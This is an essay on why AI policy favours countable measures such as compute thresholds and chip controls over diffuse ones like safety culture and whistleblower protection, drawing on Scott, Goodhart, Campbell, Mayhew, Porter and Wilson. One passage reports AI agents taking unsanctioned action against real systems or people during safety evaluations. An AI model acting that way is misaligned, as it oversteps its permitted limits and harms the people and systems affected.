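# Why technology policy favours what can be counted, and what AI safety loses by it

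## Countable and diffuse ways of governing a technology

Governments use technology policy to speed up, slow down or redirect the development of a technology. Its instruments include taxes, bans, export licences, research grants, education and support for professional standards. Some set a numerical limit, such as the tons of a pollutant a factory may emit each year or the maximum speed of computers an exporter may ship. Others, such as funding better laboratory training or encouraging engineers to report faults, try to increase skill or candour, which governments cannot count.

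Critics have long complained that governments too readily choose policies based on things they can count. Some apply this complaint to artificial intelligence (AI) safety, the field that tries to prevent accidents, misuse and loss of control as AI systems grow more capable. They argue that governments monitor chips and calculations but neglect the skills and habits of the people who build the systems, which leaves everyone less safe. Others argue that governments count chips and calculations because rules about them are enforceable. Judging between these views requires knowing which measures are countable, which is less obvious than it seems.

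### What a government can adjust

A government that wants to influence AI has about six things to work on: chips, computing power, data, algorithms, people and norms.

Chips are manufactured goods with model numbers and invoices. Computing power, or compute, is the calculation that chips perform. Compute and data each have their own unit. Developers of language models count text in tokens, each a word or a fragment of a word. Outsiders know how much text Meta used to train its Llama 3 models because the company chose to publish the figure. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical paper, reports that the largest model was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, compared with 1.8 trillion for the previous generation.

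Algorithms, the methods by which a model learns, have no natural unit. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) measured them indirectly, by estimating how much compute researchers had needed to develop 36 of the innovations in Llama 3 and in DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model. Among the innovations that took significant resources, the compute required doubled each year. Barnett's analysis nonetheless suggests that a cap on compute would not, by itself, dramatically slow this kind of invention, so being able to measure the compute gives a government little control over algorithms.

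People are even harder to govern. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) contrasts compute, which is easy to quantify, with talent, which is not, and adds that privacy and the freedoms of association and thought rightly limit how far a state may govern talent. Norms come last. These are the shared expectations about what a competent developer does before releasing a model or tells the public afterwards, and they are still forming. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, found that the industry had not yet settled on norms even for what to disclose about its frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

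### Counting calculations

Compute is measured in FLOP, short for floating-point operations. Our World in Data defines one FLOP as a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of numbers with a decimal point. The total number of FLOP measures how much calculation a computer has done, while FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures how fast it calculates. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law-journal article, compares the total to the distance a car has travelled. By the same analogy, FLOP/s is the car's speed.

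Heim and Koessler (2024) work through an example in *Training Compute Thresholds*. At full speed, Nvidia's A100 chip performs 312 trillion floating-point operations (FLOP) per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. At that rate, a thousand A100s would need roughly a year to reach 10^25 FLOP.

Training compute is the total FLOP used to build a model. Inference compute is the FLOP used each time the finished model runs. A single answer takes very little compute compared with training, but a popular model may serve hundreds of millions of people, and over its life its answers can take far more compute in total than its training did.

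Training compute has a rule of thumb that fits on one line, and it needs two facts about a model. One is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model that training changes. The other is the number of tokens in the training text. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research service, explain how the two combine. Running one token forward through the model takes about two operations per parameter. Running the error backward, to work out how each parameter should change, takes about twice as many. Two and four make six:

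training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

*Training LLaMA 3 on TPUs*, a tutorial, applies the rule to the Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters. Each token takes 6 × 70 billion, or 4.2 × 10^11, FLOP, so training on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. That is below 10^25, the threshold above which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. Training the same model on 24 trillion tokens would have crossed it. Meta's larger model, with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens, comes to 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, well above the threshold. For that model, Erben and colleagues also made a more detailed calculation that accounts for the length of the training texts. It gave 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, so the rule's estimate was about 6% too low.

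The same total can also be calculated from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the length of the run, and the share of peak speed that the chips actually achieve, which Erben and colleagues put at 20% to 60% for language models. Nvidia's H100 has a peak speed near 10^15 FLOP/s. If the chips achieved 40% of that, a cluster of 16,384, the number Meta used for its largest model, would perform 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP in about eleven days. A cluster one-eighth the size would need three months. The European Commission accepts both methods. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports two of the Commission's own examples. In the first, 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens give 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. In the second, 370,000 hours on H100 chips give 6.5 × 10^23. Only the second passes 10^23, the marker that the Commission's *General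 FAQ* gives for treating a model as general-purpose.

Training compute is about as countable as anything in AI policy, but somebody still has to decide what to include. A recital of the AI Act includes the compute used for fine-tuning (further training on narrower material) and for generating synthetic data (training text written by another model). In 2024, Heim and Koessler favoured leaving fine-tuning out, because it usually added around 1% to the compute of the main run and because later developers fine-tune the same model repeatedly. A year later, Erben and colleagues found the boundary between the main run and everything after it increasingly blurred, and preferred to count all computation that directly changes the released model's parameters.

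If a developer combines ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, into one, it is unclear whether the result should count as 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. Erben and colleagues recommend the smaller figure because it is more practical. They concede that a developer could use this rule to hide compute, though they knew of no evidence that developers were doing so.

### Legibility

Once such conventions are settled, an official in Brussels can sort models without having used them or knowing the people who built them. *Seeing Like a State* (1998), by the political scientist James C. Scott, is about the appeal of this kind of knowledge. Scott calls something legible once somebody has simplified and recorded it so that an outside authority can see it, compare it and act on it.

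Scott's lead essay for Cato Unbound's *The Trouble with the View from Above* (2010) opens with the road between Durham and Guilford, Connecticut. People in Durham call it the Guilford Road, while people in Guilford call it the Durham Road. Several other nearby towns also have a Durham Road. These names are clear to locals but would confuse an ambulance dispatcher, so state maps label the road Route 77.

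In eighteenth-century Prussia and Saxony, for example, officials wanted to know how much revenue a crown forest could yield each year. Foresters marked out sample plots, sorted the trees into five size classes, calculated the timber in each class by solid geometry, and built tables showing how much to cut. The tables left out fodder, thatch, nuts, game, medicinal bark and anything else that villagers took from the woods but the treasury could not easily turn into money. The foresters then simplified the forest itself, planting Norway spruce or Scotch pine, all of one age, in straight rows, because such a forest was easier to count and to cut. For nearly a century it gave steady timber at low cost, and the method spread around the world. But the planting had removed the undergrowth and dead wood, and with them the insects, birds and mammals that kept the soil fertile. When the soil built up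 by the old forest was exhausted, growth fell, and the uniform stands proved far more vulnerable to disease and storms.

This story is now a stock warning against government by numbers, but it supports a narrower conclusion than people often draw. The foresters did harm by rebuilding the forest to suit their measurements, not by measuring it. The harm appeared only after a run of success long enough to have satisfied any reasonable evaluation. Scott also chose the story as a cautionary example, alongside collective farms and planned cities, and a collection of failures cannot show how often legibility fails. Two of the economists who replied in Cato Unbound described benefits of legibility. Brad DeLong argued that a state cannot protect people from local disorder in places it cannot see. Donald Boudreaux pointed out that standard names and measures let strangers trade and exchange ideas over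 long distances.

### Levers and proxies

A countable lever is a policy measure defined by a unit and a number that an outsider can check, such as a limit on chip performance. The number is often a threshold above which a rule applies. A diffuse lever is a policy measure that works through many people's skills, habits or expectations and has no agreed unit. One example is building a safety culture in AI laboratories, so that people who see a problem raise it and people in charge listen.

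Countable ways of governing nearly always act on a proxy, a quantity that people measure in place of the thing they care about. Scott gives the example of a French tax on doors and windows, introduced under the Directory in the 1790s. The openings were a proxy for the size of a house, and an assessor could count them from the street. Peasants then built and altered their houses to have as few openings as possible. The treasury could recover the lost revenue by raising the rate per window, but the harm to residents' health lasted for more than a century.

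The economist Charles Goodhart, who advised the Bank of England, wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ..." (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*). Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, explains that Goodhart meant genuine regularities that depend heavily on the institutions in place when the data were collected. If a central bank restricts one kind of financial asset, for example, banks will invent another. The better-known version, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, came later. McIntyre (2000) traces it to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who was following Keith Hoskin.

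Campbell's law, from the American psychologist Donald Campbell, resembles Goodhart's law but adds a second effect. Campbell wrote that the more a quantitative social indicator is used for social decision-making, "the more subject it will ...", and the more apt "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Campbell's examples include American police forces that were under pressure to solve more crimes. They failed to record some complaints, which made the statistics less accurate. They also distorted justice itself by giving burglars lighter sentences for confessing to extra burglaries, some of which the burglars had probably not committed. Campbell also cites Soviet nail factories, which made large nails when their target was set in tons and small ones when it was set in items.

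Campbell did not think this decay was inevitable. He considered the US census and the cost-of-living index relatively resistant to it, and wanted researchers to find out why. One factor is that a proxy holds up better if it helps cause the thing one cares about than if it is only correlated with it. Bricking up a window to avoid a window tax leaves the house the same size, whereas training a model with less compute makes the model weaker, other things being equal. Heim and Koessler rest part of their case for compute thresholds on this, since the easiest way to avoid the rule also tends to reduce the risk. The link between compute and capability does shift over time, because better algorithms get more out of each FLOP.

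### Three tests for a usable number

Bommasani and colleagues propose three practical considerations for choosing the quantity behind a threshold. The first is determination time, or when the quantity can be known. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, but can learn how many people use a model only after release, which is too late for a rule about, say, the handling of training data. The second is measurability, meaning how hard the quantity is to measure and how far people agree on a method. The third is external verifiability, or whether anyone besides the developer can check the quantity. Where firms alone decide whether a rule covers them, as happened with an earlier AI policy in New York, the result can be widespread "null compliance", in which firms publish nothing and outsiders cannot tell whether they are exempt or breaking the rule.

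| Quantity | When can someone know it? | How easily can they measure it? | Can outsiders verify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training, as an estimate | Fairly easily, by established methods | Possibly, through whoever runs the data centre |
| Amount of training data | Before training | Easily, for the developer | Perhaps not at all |
| Score on a test for dangerous abilities | After development | With difficulty; experts disagree on which tests to trust | Yes, by repeating the test |
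| Number of users | After release | With difficulty, if anyone can download the model | Only with separate monitoring of the market |

Training compute does best overall, which largely explains its popularity. Yet a quantity could pass all three tests and have nothing to do with danger, such as the number of letters in a model's name. Bommasani and colleagues tell legislators to consider the purpose of a rule before its practicality. They also concede that thresholds centre on whatever people can measure, even where the measurement misses part of the risk. Although their report recommends using thresholds, this concession comes close to the critics' complaint.

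### Hard cases

The line between countable and diffuse runs through some awkward places.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* lists granting or denying student and work visas among the few, sometimes contentious, ways in which states govern talent. A visa quota is a countable lever because the government that issues the visas can count them exactly, even though people are supposed to be the uncountable input. A lever can be countable in this way without measuring what it is meant to influence. For example, a country might want know-how, the practical detail of how to design and make things, which is held largely by people and teams. It could admit ten thousand engineers under a quota and still miss the forty who had that know-how.

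Whistleblower protection, by contrast, is a diffuse lever that can still be written as a clear, enforceable law. The law can forbid AI companies to dismiss employees for reporting a danger to the authorities, and a court can decide whether a company has broken it. The lever is diffuse because its effect depends on whether thousands of employees believe the law will protect them, and it has no unit in which to measure that effect. Counting the reports would not help much, because a year with none could mean that nothing went wrong or that everyone was afraid.

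Suppose a regulator had every AI laboratory run a safety-culture survey asking staff whether they could raise a concern without harm to their careers, and one laboratory scored 4.2 out of 5. The result is quantified but not countable, and the regulator could do very little with it, because no one can say whether a 4.2 means the same at another laboratory and no outsider can check either score. Campbell expected that once opinion surveys began to decide the fate of programmes, organisations would campaign for the answers they wanted, and that something like ballot-box stuffing would follow. The survey may still be well worth running, provided that little depends on the score.

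Evaluation scores, the results of tests of what a model can do, are closer to the border between countable and diffuse. They have a unit, usually the share of tasks the model completes, and an outsider with access to the model can repeat the test. But they arrive late, and experts disagree about which tests to trust. Bommasani and colleagues describe the lack of a rigorous science of AI evaluation. By contrast, American law limits lead in children's products to 100 parts per million, and inspectors can enforce the limit because laboratories have an accepted way to measure lead. If tests for dangerous abilities became as well accepted, a limit on scores would be an ordinary countable lever. Whether something can be counted depends partly on whether people have agreed on methods and paid for inspectors.

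Governments can also lose track of things that are easy to count. A manufacturer knows exactly how many chips it has sold, but once buyers have resold them across a few borders, no government may know where they are. Erben and colleagues describe the same difficulty with training runs. A regulator can check a declared run by comparing the estimate from parameters with the estimate from hardware, but finding undeclared runs is much harder. They discuss monitoring large computing clusters and protecting whistleblowers, among other remedies. Enforcing even a purely numerical rule may therefore depend on frightened employees speaking up.

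None of these cases settles whether a lever works. A threshold by number of employees, for example, would be countable and take little time or money to apply, but it would be ineffective for AI. Bommasani and colleagues advise against it because small firms can build hugely influential models, as the Chinese company DeepSeek has shown, and because the rule would catch large companies in other industries that were merely trying AI out. Whether diffuse levers work any better has to be decided on evidence, and the difficulty of counting them is not evidence either way.

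### The argument in four premises

The claim that AI safety loses by the preference for countable levers is really four claims.

1. Policy favours countable levers beyond their merits.
2. Those levers rest on partial proxies, and the proxies wear out.
3. Some serious AI risks depend on things that nobody counts.
4. Favouring countable levers takes money, staff or attention from diffuse ones.

The conclusion is that AI safety ends up worse off than it would have been under a different mix of policies.

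The claim is that policy favours countable levers beyond their merits. The thresholds in AI laws don't prove this, because being enforceable is itself a large merit. Heim and Koessler grant that risk estimates and capability tests are better proxies for danger than training compute, but they prefer compute as a first filter because a regulator can measure it early and cheaply. If they are right, an official who chooses compute is choosing sensibly, and there is no bias to explain. To show bias, a critic needs further evidence, such as a case in which officials passed over a diffuse lever that would have achieved more for the same effort.

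Few people dispute that the proxies are partial. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes capabilities as an imperfect proxy for risk, and training compute as a more indirect one. People disagree about how fast the proxies become less reliable and whether officials can update them in time. This can happen because people respond to the rule, as Goodhart and Campbell described, or because the technology changes even while everyone complies. A regulator who keeps adjusting the number may cope with technical progress, but adjustment helps less against people with a reason to stay ahead of the rule. Ritwik Gupta and Andrew Reddie have criticised controls on AI chips on similar grounds.

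The question of which risks go uncounted is more about AI than about government, as is the computer engineer Wei Dai's distinction between safety problems that are legible to the people in charge and problems that are not. The premise is also ambiguous, because things that nobody counts today, perhaps including dangerous abilities, may be countable in five years. If so, better measurements could correct an excessive faith in numbers. The premise has force only if some of what matters, perhaps a research team's judgment or its willingness to delay a release, will remain uncountable for as long as the risk lasts.

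The argument depends on the claim that countable levers crowd out diffuse ones, which is the easiest of its four premises to overlook. If the other three hold but the two kinds of lever don't compete, governments should fill the gaps that thresholds leave, but having thresholds does no harm. The two kinds may even help each other. Under the AI Act, the developer of a model that crosses the compute threshold must evaluate it, reduce its risks and report serious incidents, and doing any of that well takes skilled people and decent habits. But legislators have limited time and agencies have limited staff, and a government that has just enacted a threshold may feel that it has dealt with AI.

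Even proof that countable approaches crowd out diffuse ones would not show that AI safety loses overall. A hundred officials who check chip exports cannot do other work, but safety loses only if that work would have reduced the danger more. Comparing the two requires an estimate of what diffuse approaches achieve, which is difficult to make because their effects are spread out.

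## Whether countable measures really dominate

Before asking whether policy favours countable levers more than they merit, we should check that it favours them at all. The answer depends on what one compares. Countable levers could make up most of the measures governments adopt, receive most of the money, or carry most of the legal force, and none of these implies the others. For example, a government can publish fifty pages on responsible innovation while spending almost nothing and binding no one.

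### By number of measures

Few of the AI policies that governments have adopted look like limits on chip performance. *Policies for Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025) counts at least 1,900 policy instruments and 89 national strategies adopted since Canada issued the first national strategy in 2017. More than a third of the instruments are strategies, regulations or public consultations. Others are awareness campaigns, research grants, student fellowships and platforms where people in the field can meet. The OECD's database, which covers more than 80 jurisdictions and organisations, is just as mixed. It lists guidelines for civil servants who use AI alongside a project for AI-supported accounting.

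American federal law is similar. AGORA, the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive, is a collection of AI laws and policies run by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and its Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO). ETO's *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA* examined 147 AI-related enactments between January 2020 and March 2025, most of them sections of the annual defence bills. Very few set performance requirements for AI systems. Most commission studies, assess the effects of AI, support research and training, bring people together or order further guidance. One lets the government pay for AI lessons for students in the Junior Reserve Officers' Training Corps, and another has the Coast Guard report every two years on unmanned vessels.

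AGORA probably undercounts countable levers, though by how much is unclear. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) explains that AGORA holds only documents that directly and substantively address AI. A rule about exporting fast chips could therefore fall outside it, even if officials wrote the rule with AI in mind. The collection is also mainly American, and many of its documents are only proposals, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map*.

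American states have been more active than Congress. They passed 150 AI-related laws in 2025, up from fewer than 10 in 2020, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Prominent examples require chatbots to disclose that they are chatbots, or require labels on AI-generated media. Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) counted 28 new laws in the first half of 2026, many of which give states more control over data centres. Data centres are among the easiest things in AI to count, but several of these laws are meant to protect other customers' electricity bills.

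*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring what share of policies rest on a numerical trigger. It covers 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and proposals from places that regulate AI but host no frontier developer, including the European Union, Japan, Brazil and Kenya. Seventeen of the twenty jurisdictions define general-purpose AI or something close to it. Fifteen of those define it by describing the technology or naming the kind of content it produces. Only the EU and South Korea add a capability trigger, which in this study means a quantity such as training compute.

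The study leaves out the United States and China, where companies build most frontier models, and American legislators favour numbers more. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that American bills on frontier AI often use training compute, its cost or company revenue to define who must comply. California's Senate Bill 53, enacted in 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Numerical triggers are therefore common in the small part of AI policy that deals with the most capable models, though they are rare in AI policy as a whole.

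Even in California's law, the countable threshold only determines which developers must comply. Above it, the law requires developers to disclose their safety protocols and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. These provisions are mostly diffuse, so classifying the law under "compute thresholds" overlooks much of what it does.

A problem that is easy to measure isn't guaranteed attention, either. *Most AI governance doesn't govern*, a forum post, points out that job losses are measurable but that responding to them requires labour ministries, schools and welfare systems to work together. Its explanation is that governance follows the tools institutions already have.

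### By money

The usual evidence that funding favours what can be counted is the CHIPS and Science Act, which Congress passed in 2022 to revive American chip manufacturing and expand research. The act appropriated some money, which agencies could spend, and authorised other sums, which later budgets may or may not supply.

In the act itself, Congress appropriated about $39 billion for factory incentives, about $11 billion for semiconductor research, and about $200 million over five years for a workforce and education fund. Factory incentives thus received nearly 200 times as much as the fund for training people to work in the factories and design their products. The National Science Foundation received $50 million from the workforce fund in each of 2025 and 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* (2026).

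For science more broadly, the act mostly authorised spending rather than providing the money, and later budgets fell short almost immediately. The Federation of American Scientists' *CHIPS and Science Funding Update* reports that in the 2023 budget, the NSF, the federal standards institute (NIST) and the Department of Energy's science office together got 12% less than the act had authorised. President Biden's request for 2024 was $5.1 billion, or 19%, below the authorised level. The gap at the NSF then grew every year.

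| Fiscal year | Authorised for the NSF | Enacted | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $11.9 billion | about $9.9 billion | 17% |
| 2024 | $15.6 billion | $9.1 billion | 42% |
| 2025 | $16.7 billion | $9.1 billion | 46% |
| 2026 | $17.8 billion | $8.75 billion | 51% |

Over the four years, the NSF received about $25 billion less than Congress had authorised. It could have used the money. The Federation of American Scientists notes that in 2020 alone, the NSF turned down more than 4,000 proposals, worth $3.9 billion, that reviewers had rated very good or better.

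Other explanations fit these figures about as well as the premise does. Congress was underfunding science authorisations long before it subsidised chip factories. The Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)* (2026) shows that appropriations also fell below the levels set by laws in 2002, 2007 and 2010. If Congress usually appropriates less for science than it authorises, the shortfall since 2022 is weak evidence of a preference for factories.

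We still need to explain why Congress paid for the factories up front. A shortage of chips during the pandemic had idled car plants, and legislators feared depending on Taiwan. Chip companies also lobbied for the subsidies, and a company is unlikely to start a plant costing billions on a promise that Congress must renew each year. These reasons could explain the decision even if Congress had no preference for things that are easy to count.

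Party politics makes the later years even harder to interpret. For 2026, President Trump asked for $3.9 billion for the NSF, and Congress provided more than twice that. The administration was particularly hostile to programmes meant to broaden participation in science, many of which sit in the NSF's education budget. That dispute was over the programmes' purpose, and a programme with easily counted results might have fared no better.

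A fairer test is to compare accounts within the NSF, where the same legislators fund equipment, research and education in the same bill. In 2026 the account for building major facilities and equipment received 67% of its authorised amount, research received 52%, and education received 33%. This is the order we would expect if the premise were true. However, the partisan fight over education could explain the last figure, and President Trump had cancelled all $234 million of the construction account the year before. There are also exceptions in the other direction, such as CyberCorps, which pays for students' cybersecurity training in return for government service and got $16 million more than its authorised amount in 2023.

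The budgets also may not show a preference for what can be counted, since an official can count fellowships as easily as factories. They may show instead that legislators prefer buildings and equipment to people, which is close to the critics' complaint but not the same. The act was about semiconductors and science, and AI safety was at most a small part of it.

Figures specific to AI are less decisive. According to Stanford HAI, the number of state-backed AI supercomputers in Europe and Central Asia rose from 3 in 2018 to 44 in 2025, and North America had 41. But *Policies for Artificial Intelligence (AI)* finds that rich countries are more likely than poor ones to fund research grants and student fellowships as well as computing infrastructure, so richer governments seem to spend more on all three.

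The public institutes that test AI models receive far less money. Britain committed £100 million in 2023 to the taskforce that became its AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute. In 2024 Congress allowed up to $10 million for the American equivalent, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. That is about one four-thousandth of the factory incentives. A testing institute needs skilled people more than buildings, so it would always cost less than a chip plant, but $10 million would have been small even for a team of a few dozen.

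### By legal force

The case that countable measures dominate is strongest for legal penalties. Someone who wilfully breaks American export rules, including those on advanced AI chips, can face up to 20 years in prison, while a developer that ignores the passage on safety culture in a national strategy breaks no law.

Much of AI governance is of the second sort. Only 22% of the provisions that Schwab and colleagues collected are in binding law. Outside the EU, none of the jurisdictions they studied legally requires developers to have their models evaluated. Governments have given almost none of the evaluation bodies in the sample the power to act on what they find. Such bodies can still learn a great deal without being able to stop a release. In July 2026, for example, Britain's AI Security Institute described nineteen occasions, across ten evaluation runs, when AI agents took unsanctioned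 action against real systems or people.

The EU's AI Act shows how a number can have more legal force than the practices it is meant to bring about. The act itself sets the compute threshold and the general duties that crossing it triggers, but the most detailed account of how to fulfil those duties is in the accompanying Code of Practice, which binds only the companies that sign it. A developer that doesn't sign still has legal duties, but it has much more room to argue about what they require.

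Most binding AI rules, though, forbid or require particular conduct, and are neither countable nor diffuse. The Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a federal crime to distribute intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and gives online platforms 48 hours to remove them after a report. A prosecutor does not need to know how much compute produced the image. Schwab and colleagues found nearly four times as many prohibitions on what people do with an AI system as on what the system can do. At most three of the twenty binding instruments in their sample use a capability trigger to define which models they cover.

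Some policies, such as bans on deepfakes, fit neither of the premise's two categories: countable levers, and skills and norms. If a legislature passes ten such bans and one compute threshold, most of its measures fall outside both categories, so neither dominates.

### Proposals for international agreements

Treaty proposals show what people would limit if they could start afresh. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight in *How to Catch a GPU*. Four set limits in FLOP, while the other four focus on verification and don't specify a numerical limit.

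All four proposals would have a treaty count compute, but their limits differ by up to a factor of a thousand. One would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, another above 10^25, and two above 10^27. The two with the highest limit would also require a licence from 10^25 upward. Meta's largest Llama 3 model, at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, would have been illegal under two of the proposals and would have needed a licence under the other two.

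Seven of the eight proposals include on-site inspectors, and seven include a registry of chip locations. Five protect whistleblowers, and two would monitor where AI researchers work. The measures that rely on people mostly help enforce the countable limit. Koopmanschap and Barten list them among the ways to find hidden chips, because satellites become much less useful for facilities with fewer than about 10,000 H100s or their equivalent. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre container with no distinctive cooling equipment outside. These proposals protect whistleblowers mainly so that they can reveal hidden chips, and only incidentally so that they can report that a laboratory has become careless.

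The eight proposals cannot show how popular compute limits are, because Koopmanschap and Barten selected only agreements that rely on controlling hardware. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews proposals made since 2023 and then makes its own, in which a compute threshold determines which developers need close oversight. As in California, people would then have to make judgements about the developers above the threshold, with auditors examining their models, information security and governance.

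### What remains of the premise

Countable measures do not dominate AI policy by number. Spending, chiefly on chip factories, gives some support to the claim that they dominate, but lobbying, the chip shortage and the long history of underfunded science could explain much of that pattern. It is true, more narrowly, that when governments write binding rules specifically for the most capable models, they tend to put a number in the law to decide whom it covers and leave the details of good practice to weaker instruments. This imbalance would be a bias only if officials could have made the provisions on good practice stronger without disproportionate drawbacks.

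## Why officials and legislators choose what can be counted

Officials might favour countable levers because those levers work well, or because choosing them helps the officials. Political scientists, historians and economists have proposed several explanations, most of them long before there were laws about AI. They were thinking of dams, police forces and school tests, and some of their explanations are for a different preference from the one critics complain about.

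### Taking credit

In *Congress* (1974), the political scientist David Mayhew asked what members would do if they wanted above all to win re-election. One answer is credit claiming, or trying to make voters and other useful people believe that the member personally got the government to do something they like. Congress has 535 members, so hardly anyone believes a member who claims to have curbed inflation. Many others supported the same bill, and voters can't easily find out who did the work.

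Members therefore look for what Mayhew calls particularized benefits. Such a benefit goes to one person, group or district, on a small enough scale that people can credit a single member with it. It also seems to be granted case by case, with the member having a hand in the decision. A dam is ideal, and Mayhew remarks that a member may get credit even for one he had nothing to do with building.

A senator can likewise stand in front of a new chip factory. If engineers become slightly more willing to report faults, she has nothing comparable to show, and if that willingness prevents an accident, nobody will know. Mayhew's account predicts that legislators will prefer the factory even if both would do equal good.

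Legislators' search for credit doesn't predict a preference for counting. Mayhew contrasts particularized benefits with social security cheques, which do not depend on a member's favour. *Governing by Numbers* (Rose, 2020) describes governments distributing grants to local authorities and health agencies by complex numerical formulas. Those formulas are thoroughly countable, yet a legislator seeking credit should dislike them. A limit on training compute also gives no district a benefit of its own, such as a dam. A legislator who votes for one is mostly doing what Mayhew calls position taking, or publicly stating a view that voters may like, and a speech about responsible innovation would serve that purpose too.

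The effect on elections is also uncertain. *Deficits, Democrats, and Distributive Benefits* (1997) reports that earlier studies had largely failed to link spending in a district to re-election. Its own analysis of House incumbents in the 1980s found that extra federal money helped Democrats a great deal but Republicans hardly at all. Legislators may seek credit anyway. Mayhew doubted that many of them felt able to wait for precise evidence.

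### Numbers as protection

The historian Theodore Porter (1996), in *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity*, an essay that draws on his book *Trust in Numbers*, argues that experts rely heavily on numbers largely when others distrust their judgment, though people often take such reliance as a sign that experts are in charge. Distrusted experts have to show that they followed a rule, whereas trusted ones can simply use their judgment.

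Porter's main example is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which built dams and levees. Early in the twentieth century, according to *U.S. Army Engineers and the Rise of Cost-Benefit Analysis*, people usually accepted the Corps' figures on its authority alone. In 1936 Congress required the Corps to find that a flood-control project's benefits exceeded its costs before it could go ahead. Congress was also funding far more water projects, which gave opponents more reason to fight. Electricity companies objected to public dams and railways to public canals, and both sent representatives to hearings to dispute the Corps' assumptions about freight, power use and interest rates. They won few of these disputes, but they made it hard for the Corps to defend a figure by citing its engineers' experience.

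The Army Corps of Engineers and the Bureau of Reclamation, which built irrigation dams, both wanted to build a large dam on the Kings River in California. A presidential directive made the choice depend on whether irrigation or flood control would bring the greater benefit. The agencies calculated benefits differently and reached contradictory answers. Congress backed the Corps, President Roosevelt backed the Bureau, and the fight lasted more than a decade. To avoid another like it, the government moved towards uniform methods, and agencies recruited economists to apply them.

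If Porter is right, countable rules should be most common where officials have powerful opponents and little standing of their own. A new AI regulator facing some of the world's richest companies fits that description well. It would find it easier to defend a calculation that a model had taken 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train than an opinion that a laboratory was careless.

The Kings River dispute also shows the limits of this protection, since a number settles little when each side can choose how to calculate it. We can't tell from an official's reason for wanting numbers whether the public gains from them. Officials who count because nobody trusts them may serve the public better than trusted officials who don't count. Issues in Science and Technology's *In Numbers We Trust*, a review of Porter's book, contrasts the open, quantitative and adversarial American style of regulation with a closed and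 informal British one, and finds flaws in both. It blames the British "mad cow" epidemic largely on a complacent government that had failed even to create a database of affected herds.

### Work that nobody can observe

The political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted government agencies by whether managers can observe what their staff do and whether they can observe the results.

| | Results are observable | Results are hard to observe |
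|---|---|---|
| **Work is observable** | Production agency, such as a tax office | Procedural agency, such as an army in peacetime |
| **Work is hard to observe** | Craft agency, such as a team of investigators | Coping agency, such as a school |

Agencies that can't observe their results tend to measure their own activity instead. Wilson (1993), in *The Problem of Defining Agency Success*, uses the police as an example. Crime depends on much besides policing, so a rising murder rate does not prove that the police have failed. Police forces report response times, arrests and the share of crimes they clear up, but Wilson warns that these figures may have no relationship to crime or public order.

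An AI safety agency would probably be procedural, because its managers could count the models it had tested and the reports it had read, but not the disasters it had prevented. If Wilson is right, the agency would come to judge itself by tests and reports, whether or not they made anyone safer. His account explains what an agency counts once it exists, but not why a legislature would choose a chip limit over a training programme, because either could leave an agency unable to observe its results.

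Wilson still wanted the police to measure things, but smaller ones, such as the condition of a single neighbourhood. They could pay a resident to count panhandlers and suspected drug dealers at set times, or telephone residents before and after a change in policing. He expected only a minority of police chiefs to want to do this. Still, his proposal suggests that some of what seems uncountable from headquarters can be counted locally.

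### Rules and standards

Lawyers make a related choice between rules and standards whenever they draft a law. A rule, such as a speed limit, settles in advance what people may do. A standard, such as a duty to drive with reasonable care, leaves a court to settle much of that afterwards. Louis Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) argues that rules usually take more work to create, because somebody has to find the right answer beforehand, while standards usually take more work to apply, both for people deciding how to act and for the courts that judge them.

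The better choice therefore depends on how often the question comes up. Suppose a rule costs $1 million to work out and $100 to apply to each case, while a standard costs $100,000 to work out and $1,000 to apply to each case. The total costs are equal at a thousand cases, and beyond that the rule is cheaper.

Kaplow's analysis fits existing AI laws well. Many companies need to know whether a law on frontier models covers them, and a numerical threshold lets nearly all of them see at once that it doesn't. Only a few companies need to know what adequate risk management for such a model involves, and the answer changes quickly, so a broad duty makes more sense there. California and the European Union both did roughly this, so their use of thresholds may reflect efficient drafting rather than a bias towards what can be counted.

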